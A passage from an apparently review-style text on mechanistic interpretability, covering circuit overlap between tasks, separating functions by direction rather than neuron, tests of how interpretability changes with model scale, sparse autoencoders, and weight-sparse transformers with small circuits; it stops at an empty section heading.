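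Researchers disagree about whether tasks that share components are solved by the same method. Merullo and colleagues present overlap between circuits as support for general-purpose building blocks, but Li and Subramani object that overlap is heavy even between addition and science questions. Their objection is right about counts of shared components, especially MLP blocks, though it is weaker for attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits each had roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three heads belonged to all six. Hanna and colleagues also found more overlap between tasks that could plausibly use the same method. The names task, a colours task and a task about which object is in which box shared 27 per cent of their connections on average, compared with a median of 11 per cent across all pairs of tasks.

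The two studies of MLP neurons are harder to reconcile on whether a task can be described by its neurons. Li and Subramani conclude that neuron circuits vary too much between examples to characterise a task. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for one task also mattered for other tasks in its domain, which would be strange if those neurons did not recur even across examples of the first task. The small recurring core may explain both results. Alternatively, larger models may be more consistent, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that a model with more capacity could give each task a circuit that is both stable and distinct. Nobody has measured how consistent neuron circuits are from example to example in the larger models that Han and colleagues studied.

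These differences matter when someone wants to change one ability without affecting others. Li and Subramani warn that methods for editing facts may affect unrelated behaviour, because these methods alter weight matrices that many tasks use. They consider their results less relevant to methods that change one direction in the activations, since two tasks can use the same component but depend on different directions within it.

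## Functions separated by direction rather than by neuron

As the small network that adds two numbers and judges a colour showed, two tasks can share every neuron and still be independent if each relies on its own direction. Suppose the network now rotates the sum $s$ and the colour $c$ by about 37 degrees before storing them in its two neurons:

$$n_1 = 0.8s - 0.6c, \qquad n_2 = 0.6s + 0.8c$$

The next layer reverses the rotation by computing the sum as $0.8n_1 + 0.6n_2$ and the colour as $0.8n_2 - 0.6n_1$. If the sum $s$ is 10 and the colour $c$ is 5, the neurons hold 5 and 10. To remove the sum, we subtract 10 times the direction (0.8, 0.6), which leaves −3 and 4 in the neurons.

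| Removed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum output | Colour output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Neuron 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Sum direction | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Colour direction | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron makes both answers wrong, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would call the network entangled. But removing either direction sets one answer to zero and leaves the other correct.

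A rotation can separate the functions here because their directions are perpendicular. If neuron 1 instead encoded $s + c$ and neuron 2 encoded only $c$, the directions would be 45 degrees apart, and no rotation could line them up with separate axes. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 would still isolate the sum, but that requires a shear, which changes the angle between the directions.

### Three levels of modularity

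Saha and colleagues turn these cases into a hierarchy. At each level they look for a transformation $Q$ that sorts a network's activations $h$ into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Block $z_A$ should serve function A, block $z_B$ should serve function B, and the residual $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may be any rotation. At the linear level, it may be any reversible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. Each family of maps includes the previous one, so the strictest level at which the functions separate describes how the network is organised.

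For recurrent networks, the researchers record activations during both tasks. They then adjust $Q$ and two linear readouts until $z_A$ alone is enough to answer task A and $z_B$ alone is enough for task B. This doesn't establish that the network itself relies on those blocks, so the researchers test that by ablation. They run the original network on new trials, and at every time step they apply $Q$, set one block to zero and convert the result back into neuron activations.

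They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(\Delta'_A, \Delta'_B),\; 0\big)$$

Here $\Delta_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A when its own block is removed, and $\Delta'_A$ is the drop when the other task's block is removed. In one experiment, ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicated which to report. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

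| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller of the two intended losses is 31.4 points and the larger unintended loss is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Only linear maps achieved this separation. Reordering and rotation scored near zero for every block size the researchers tried. The separation is incomplete, because removing the residual lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points.

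Ablation matters because a network can carry information along a direction without depending on that direction for its answers. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion. It predicted the strength well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Recurrent networks with many tasks

The hierarchy matters most for a 2019 result. Neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once and found clusters of specialised neurons with some activation functions but not with tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 tasks, using tanh in some networks and, in others, softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, whose output is always positive. They then tried to separate two tasks with no computation in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a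 stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of neurons varied more than three times as much during one of these tasks as during the other, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

| Level | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from choosing neurons by how much they varied in each task. Searching for a better choice of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The tanh networks were therefore modular in a way that could not be found by selecting neurons. However, even the best linear map separated their tasks less cleanly than those of the softplus networks.

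Both kinds of network exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on every task, so a difference in capability does not explain why only one had specialised neurons. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, offer an explanation based on the sign of the activations. Computations that might interfere with one another work best in perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular when the products of their activations, neuron by neuron, add up to zero. If activations can't be negative, no product can cancel another, so the patterns must use different neurons. If they can be negative, patterns such as (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular even though they share both neurons. Driscoll and colleagues add that the effect also depends on the activity penalty they used in training.

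*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* gives this some indirect support. On two simple tasks, the activity of networks with sigmoid neurons followed paths similar to those of ReLU networks, while tanh networks followed different ones. Sigmoid neurons level off at high inputs, as tanh neurons do, but their outputs are never negative, so tanh's negative outputs are a more likely cause of the difference than its leveling off.

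Restricting values to be positive is a structural pressure because it constrains the network's form. This restriction seems to determine whether modules line up with neurons, but functions separated by direction even without it.

Driscoll and colleagues also found that the modules corresponded to subtasks rather than whole tasks. Their networks learned 15 tasks, several of which required remembering a direction. These tasks shared a single ring attractor, a circle of stable states, each representing one remembered direction. In a softplus network, silencing one cluster of neurons harmed performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Similar clusters existed in tanh networks but were not aligned with neurons.

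The researchers expected this sharing to result from limited space in the network, but it persisted in networks nearly ten times as large that they trained without noise. Sharing also made new tasks easier to learn. After training a network on two tasks that together contained the subtasks needed for a third, they froze its internal connections and trained only the input signal that identified the third task. The network learned this task about as quickly and as well as one that had practised all 14 others. When the earlier tasks lacked the required subtasks, learning was much slower or failed. Training on related tasks can therefore produce reusable parts even when a network has plenty of space, though these tasks came from a small set with obvious parts in common.

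### Images and sentences

For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on matched examples instead of task answers. They repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, then trained $Q$ so that one block placed pictures of the same scene close together and the other placed pictures in the same style close together.

They looked up each new picture's 99 nearest neighbours within each block. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, the neighbours in the style block included 1.1 times as many pictures of the matching style as those in the content block when $Q$ could only reorder neurons. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other vision models followed the same pattern. The exceptions were the ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, where both ratios stayed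 below 1.3 even with a linear map.

They applied the same method to grammar and meaning in three language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They matched sentences by meaning (paraphrases) or by grammar (the same template with different words). In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the three, neither block was better at finding its own kind of match when the method reordered neurons. With a linear map, the meaning block retrieved grammatical matches only about 5 per cent as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block retrieved paraphrases about 21 per cent as often as the meaning block did.

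These results come from retrieval rather than ablation, so they are weaker evidence of functional modularity than the results from recurrent networks. The models contain separable information about style or grammar, but they might not use it separately, just as the motion networks did not depend on the direction that best predicted motion. Saha and colleagues propose testing whether removing the content block impairs object recognition but not texture judgements. Paraphrases also tend to share words, so the meaning block may partly detect vocabulary.

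### Roles and fillers

Subspaces can also organise the parts of a single input. A network that represented a sentence by adding up a vector for each word could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". A tensor product representation solves this by pairing each item, the filler, with its position, the role:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means to multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, and $W$ and $b$ reshape the total into a vector of the right size. In a small example, "cats" is the number 10, "dogs" is 5, and the subject and object roles are the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). "Cats chase dogs" is then represented by (5, 10), the same pair of activations as in the rotated network, and "dogs chase cats" by (−2, 11).

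McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks develop this form on their own. They chose a set of roles, fitted the formula to a network's internal vectors, and then replaced those vectors with the formula's output. If the network still answers correctly, the formula has captured the information the rest of the network needs to answer.

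They began with four architectures trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks averaged at least 97 per cent accuracy in all 12 combinations of architecture and task. They then replaced the input tokens' vectors at every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points.

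The formula also allows precise edits. In the model's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as though it had read about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90 per cent of the time on average. Editing only a word's own vectors was usually enough to change the word, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited the vectors of other tokens. The model therefore represents the structure of a sentence across tokens as well as neurons.

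This is good evidence that several architectures keep content and position in a regular, separable form. It is less informative about whether their computations are modular, because the formula describes the vectors but not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues also studied only tasks that a simple program could do perfectly. Much of ordinary language is less systematic, so the formula may describe it less well.

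### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible enough search can find almost any structure in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the map between them can take any form. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. Such a map can do the computation itself, so a successful match reveals little about the network.

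Restricting the search to linear maps removes much, but not all, of this freedom. A linear map for a network of 256 neurons still has 65,536 adjustable numbers. Some of the maps that Saha and colleagues learned for images stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, which can magnify differences that are very small in the network.

Their best answer to this concern is a set of searches that were expected to fail, and they did fail. When the two tasks were the same except for an added delay or context rule, the index reached at most 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26 in this set of tests, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the content and style labels also returned the image ratios to about 1.

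These controls make it unlikely that the linear maps created the separation in the recurrent networks. Small differences between levels are harder to interpret, because the linear search favoured the more flexible level. It started from the best rotation, and the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on an estimate of the dissociation. The rise from 0.37 to 0.47 in tanh networks is weaker evidence than the rise from 0.00 to 0.37. For images and sentences, shuffled labels do not rule out a separation that was already present in the inputs, since pictures in one style share colours and textures. Running the same search on untrained models would show how much of the separation comes from training.

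McCoy and colleagues' formula fitted worse when they defined each letter's role by its neighbours, which gave 729 roles, than when they defined it by position, which gave 21. Its success therefore does not simply come from having more numbers to adjust. They also withheld some pairings, such as the letter C in third place, while fitting the formula. In nearly all the networks, the formula predicted vectors for those pairings well enough to beat a strong guessing strategy, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was an exception.

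### What supervision leaves out

All of these searches began with functions or roles that the researchers had already named. When such a search succeeds, a person can correctly state what a subspace is for and can switch it off or edit it. In that sense the subspace is understandable, but how it works may still be unclear. The residual, which affected both tasks in the motion and colour networks, may also be unclear.

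Shai and colleagues knew which five processes to look for because they had designed them. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not know which functions to look for, so a supervised search is better suited to controlling a known ability than to discovering an unexpected one. Sparse autoencoders don't require a list of functions in advance, but they have had mixed success.

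## Comparing models of different sizes

The most direct way to find out whether more capable networks are easier to understand is to apply one test to many models and compare the scores. GPT-2 lacked the specialised reasoning neurons of much larger models, and the circuits of OLMo-2-1B mostly became less consistent during training, but these results are only hints because neither measured how well people can say what a model's parts do. Researchers have tested this on image models, where people can look at the pictures that activate a neuron. For language models, they have mostly had to rely on features found by a second network.

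### Olah's curve

The best-known prediction of how interpretability changes with model strength is a curve drawn by Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger published it online as evhub (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The curve starts high, because anyone can read the coefficients of a simple statistical model such as linear regression. It then dips, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper, and the curve rises until performance is roughly human. It then falls again as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but unfamiliar to people.

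Olah said, for example, that InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate one from 2012. AlexNet is larger, with about 60 million parameters to InceptionV1's 6.8 million, so the example links ease of interpretation to capability or design, not size.

Olah expected the last part of the curve to slope down gradually. He thought people could still understand the concepts in a program like the go program AlphaGo, but only with more and more effort. Daniel Filan, who worked on the clustering experiments with small networks, replied that even if a model has clear concepts, they may be hard to recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover human concepts from brain wiring. He added that go players had learned a lot from the moves of go programs but, as far as he knew, nothing from their internals.

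In the online discussion *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah later wrote that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition, based on informal impressions of a few image models. He found a network that recognises handwritten digits easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, large convolutional networks perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 easier still. He suggested that the later models may have been easier to understand because their training data was harder, which leaves less room for memorising, or because they had less superposition. He also wrote that the pattern could be specific to vision.

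Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve applies to language models, because single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. One suggested reason is that tokens are discrete, so a tiny model can apply clean rules to them directly. An image model must first turn pixels into something meaningful. Olah thinks superposition largely determines how easy language models are to understand, because their features are usually much rarer than those of image models, and networks benefit most from overlapping rare features.

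### Fraction, amount and effort

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the curve might hold for the total amount of capability people can explain, even if the share they can explain keeps falling. The total and the share can easily move in opposite directions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 10 | 1,000 |
| Abilities people can explain | 9 | 300 |
| Fraction explained | 90% | 30% |
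| Working days per explanation | 1 | 5 |

People understand far more about the large model, but they also can't explain 700 of its abilities, compared with one of the small model's. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The unexplained abilities matter most to someone who wants to rule out a hidden dangerous one, while someone who wants to repair a known ability may only need an explanation that doesn't take too long to find.

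### Image models and human judges

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. They picked at least 84 units at random from each model. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel that applies the same detector across the whole image. A participant saw nine pictures that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each unit.

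When the example pictures were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models. No model scored higher than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored lower. The models classified images with about 60 to 85 per cent accuracy, but the more accurate ones were not more legible. Pre-training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not improve legibility overall, though it may have improved it in later layers and reduced it in early ones.

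Even the 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because one of the two new photographs was among those that activated the unit most in the whole collection, and the other was among those that activated it least. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, participants did much worse. They had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it usually behaves. A person can also pick the right photograph by matching its colours, without being able to say what the unit detects.

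The test also scores a model by its individual units, as the researchers acknowledge. Saha and colleagues found that most image models separate content from style along directions rather than by neuron, so a larger model could have more legible directions without having more legible units. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers have to design for legibility if they want it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that interpretability scores improved with computing power in language models designed this way.

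### An automated test of 835 models

Human judges are expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of examples. The program estimates the probability of a correct choice as

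$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of examples, $\alpha$ adjusts the result to match human scores, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The program's averages for the nine original models correlated at 0.98 with the human averages. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum possible given the noise in the human answers. The researchers also used the program to pick untested units that should be very easy or very hard, and new participants found the first group easy and the second hard.

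GoogLeNet had the highest average score of 835 models, though averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between models. Much of the variation seemed to come from a subset of units that scored close to chance rather than from a general decline. GoogLeNet was already close to human accuracy on the standard image test, so a decline in later models is compatible with Olah's curve.

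These 835 models differ in architecture and training data as well as accuracy, so the researchers also followed a single network, a ResNet-50, through 100 passes over its training images. Its score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then fell while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people recognise easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the fraction of units that people can understand falls during training, but the total amount of behaviour they can explain may not, because a network of colour detectors can do very little.

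Units in wider layers scored higher, which is expected if extra width reduces superposition. Units in deeper layers also scored higher, and deeper layers are often wider, so the effect of width is uncertain. Size and capability could have opposite effects, because width could make units easier to understand while better performance could require more complicated units.

Another automated comparison supports part of Olah's original impression. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) checked its scores against human judgements and found that vision transformers and smaller, weaker convolutional networks usually scored low. Legibility could therefore rise with capability within one family of designs but fall across all models, if many of the most accurate models belong to a less legible family. The two scores are hard to reconcile on GoogLeNet,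 a small and fairly weak convolutional network by current standards.

### Autoencoder error in larger language models

Single neurons are a poor test for language models, so researchers have measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct their activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a series of them on GPT-4 at OpenAI. Their version keeps a fixed number of the most active dictionary entries for each token, $k$, and sets the rest to zero. They measured the error relative to always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. For $k = 32$, the formula they fitted works out at

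$$\text{error} \approx 1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

where $n$ is the number of entries in the dictionary. A million entries leave an error of about 36 per cent, 16 million leave 30 per cent, and no number of entries brings it below 20. The activations may contain noise, or structure that a sum of a few features cannot capture. Allowing 128 active entries lowers the floor to about 18 per cent, but a person explaining a single token then has four times as many entries to read. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula at one layer, as *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out, so the floor may be different elsewhere in the model.

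They also compared models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. With $k$ fixed at 32, larger models needed more dictionary entries to reach the same error, and adding entries reduced the error more slowly. This is good evidence that describing a model takes more effort as it gets larger, since the architecture and the tool stayed the same. The evidence that larger models are inherently harder to describe is weaker, because they may use more features at once, and a fixed $k$ would then put them at a disadvantage.

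Comparing models with poorly matched autoencoders can reverse the trend. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) describes three ready-made autoencoders for language models of 70 million, 124 million and 2 billion parameters. The autoencoders' error fell as the models grew, but the researchers attribute this to a difference in the share of dictionary entries active at once, which was more than 100 times higher for the largest model than for the smallest.

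It is also difficult to translate a reconstruction error into a fraction of the model explained. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with one layer's activations replaced by the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million entries. This recovered 98.2 per cent of the performance that GPT-4 loses when those activations are set to zero. But setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. By another measure, the modified GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

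Such a model would still be far more capable than GPT-2, so a dictionary can miss a large part of a strong model and still capture more capability than a complete account of a weak one. But reconstruction is only a first step towards making a model understandable, because somebody also has to work out what the entries mean. At one minute per entry, one person would need more than 130 years of full-time work to label 16 million entries.

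More capable models could do much of this labelling. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained small adapters that let Qwen-2.5 models describe their own activations in words. The descriptions improved as the models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' ability to describe the same topics when asked directly improved more slowly and levelled off at an intermediate size, so greater knowledge doesn't fully explain the gain.

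A description makes a feature legible only if it is correct, and automated checks can miss mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that this feature activates on every "stop" scores highly under a common method, because the method largely ignores false alarms. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies shortcuts in public evaluation data that can also inflate such scores.

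### Features shared between languages

A larger model can also be easier to understand because it reuses one feature where a smaller model has several. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares how much Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model share features across languages. The researchers took paragraphs in English, French and Chinese with their translations and recorded every feature that activated anywhere in each text. For each paragraph and its translation, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either, and compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

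In both models, features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared between languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features than the smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic reported that the proportion was more than twice as large.

The shared features also affected the answers. When the prompt asked for the opposite of "small", the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in whichever of the three languages the prompt used. They could also change the word or the language without changing the rest of the computation, as a factored representation should allow. But they had to make the synonym features six times as active as normal, so they had probably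 found only part of the mechanism.

This kind of sharing makes a model less modular by language but easier to understand. If a small model has separate features for "opposite" in French and Chinese, people have to explain both, as with the small networks that learned addition twice. Someone who measured only how well a model separates languages could conclude that the larger model was more tangled.

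Two models are a small sample, and Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap score rises with the length of the text, perhaps because stray activations accumulate. To check, they compared single sentences from English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. Among unrelated texts, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. They conclude that the model builds up a richer representation of the meaning as it processes the text, although they describe such updates as preliminary.

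Differences in training data could also explain the gap between the two Claude models, for example if the larger one was trained on more Chinese text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages. Sharing features across languages therefore doesn't seem to require one particular mixture, but this doesn't show how much of the gap between the Claude models comes from size.

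### Planning a later word

Larger models also acquire mechanisms that smaller ones lack. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for one such mechanism, planning, in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of the later word that both causes the model to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

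The two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The researchers then examined the models with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what an MLP block computes. In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and activated other features that favour "an". When the researchers set planning features like this one to zero, the model became less likely to choose "an" when it was correct.

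The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features, but far fewer of them were active when the model chose wrongly. Making these features five times as active greatly improved the choice of "an". In this case, the mechanism was understandable before the ability was reliable, and it worked more consistently in the more capable model.

The results for rhyming couplets were less clear. The largest model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. The researchers could often make the second line end with a different rhyme by changing the features for a sound at the end of the first line. But the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so there was little sign of backward planning. Anthropic had found both forward and backward planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a "rabbit" feature was active before the model wrote a line that led up to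 the word.

Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piecemeal, with different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. If so, people can explain more in a larger model, but doing so takes more work because one explanation does not cover every kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen compared models from only one family, partly because nobody had published transcoders for similarly capable models from other families. They add that such research on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare.

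They also suggest why models learn to plan late. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text, so if it wrongly predicts "a", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting "accountant". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own complete answers, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer, and training may favor planning more strongly. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning would test this while keeping size and architecture fixed. The researchers would need a dictionary that describes both versions equally well, because a change in the dictionary's accuracy could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

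### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of their field. If it is right, explaining one model could save effort on the next. There are some signs of this. Hanna and Ameisen note that a circuit for two-step reasoning in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters looks similar to one in Claude, a much larger model.

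Convergence in this sense does not imply modularity. Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together, which depends only on the distances between points. Suppose one network stores a sum and a colour in separate neurons, and another stores them after the rotation used in the previous section. If two inputs have sums of 10 and 7 and colours of 5 and 1, they are 5 apart in both networks, because rotation preserves distance. The two networks therefore match on this comparison, even though only the first stores the sum and the colour in separate neurons.

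| | Change in neuron 1 | Change in neuron 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotated | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose one network has a neuron for each function, and a second has the same activations rotated so that no neuron matches a single function. A comparison based on distances between activations would rate the two as identical, because rotation preserves every distance. It would also rate two networks as identical if both mixed their functions in the same way, which can happen when networks converge on the same mixture.

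Convergence doesn't guarantee that models will be easy to understand, since they could all converge on concepts that people don't have, as in the last part of Olah's curve. Even similarity to people may not be enough. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked their nine image models by how closely the models' decisions matched human ones, and the units of the more human-like models were no easier to understand.

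## Language models trained with most connections removed

Ordinary training does not penalize connections. If it produced the simplest possible circuits anyway, forcing a language model to work with very few connections would simplify its circuits only a little. If the circuits become much simpler, the pressure to be capable was not enough to simplify them that far, and the loss of performance or the extra computing power shows how much the simplification requires. Measurements of the simplification and of what it requires are both rough, because they also depend on how researchers find circuits and on what computer chips do efficiently.

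In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with most connections removed. These sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss, but took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run.

### Training with few connections

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, trained on Python code that larger models had generated. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Gradient descent still calculates a change for every weight, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough to keep. Training starts with all connections, and the number allowed falls gradually over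 the first half of the run.

Removing most connections changes how the model can store a concept. In most of these models, the residual stream has 2,048 numbers, called channels. If a concept were spread over 200 channels, a neuron would need 200 connections to read it. Keeping each concept in one or two channels uses far fewer of the scarce connections. Weight sparsity therefore discourages the rotated arrangements in which functions have their own directions but share every neuron. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations at most points in the model to be nonzero, which puts a second constraint on its structure.

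### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The parts they counted were much smaller than whole attention heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

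The search gives each node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node stays, and otherwise its activation is frozen at its average over the training text. The model's own weights do not change. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no slope to follow, so the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve instead. The final circuit is the smallest one found with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 per cent.

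The researchers then tested the circuits by ablation. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average, but did it very badly when they froze only the circuit's few nodes.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One sparse model chooses the correct closing mark using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In its earliest MLP block, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, so it detects quotations. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so its sign indicates the type.

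An attention head in a later layer connects these neurons to the answer. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, attends most to the positions that match best, and copies a value from them. In this circuit, the key comes from the detector and the value comes from the type neuron. The query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to the opening mark.

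In an invented example, the match scores 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The head then puts $e^6/(e^6+10)$, or about 98 per cent, of its attention on the mark. If the type neuron's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to trace such a circuit without being told the task.

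Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, below that of the 10-token flat list. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting an unseen mistake in the full model is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

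But the bracket circuit is harder to separate from its surroundings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the explanation leaves out add another 1,217. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the team, acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much less interpretable than those in the isolated circuits.

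### The price of simpler circuits

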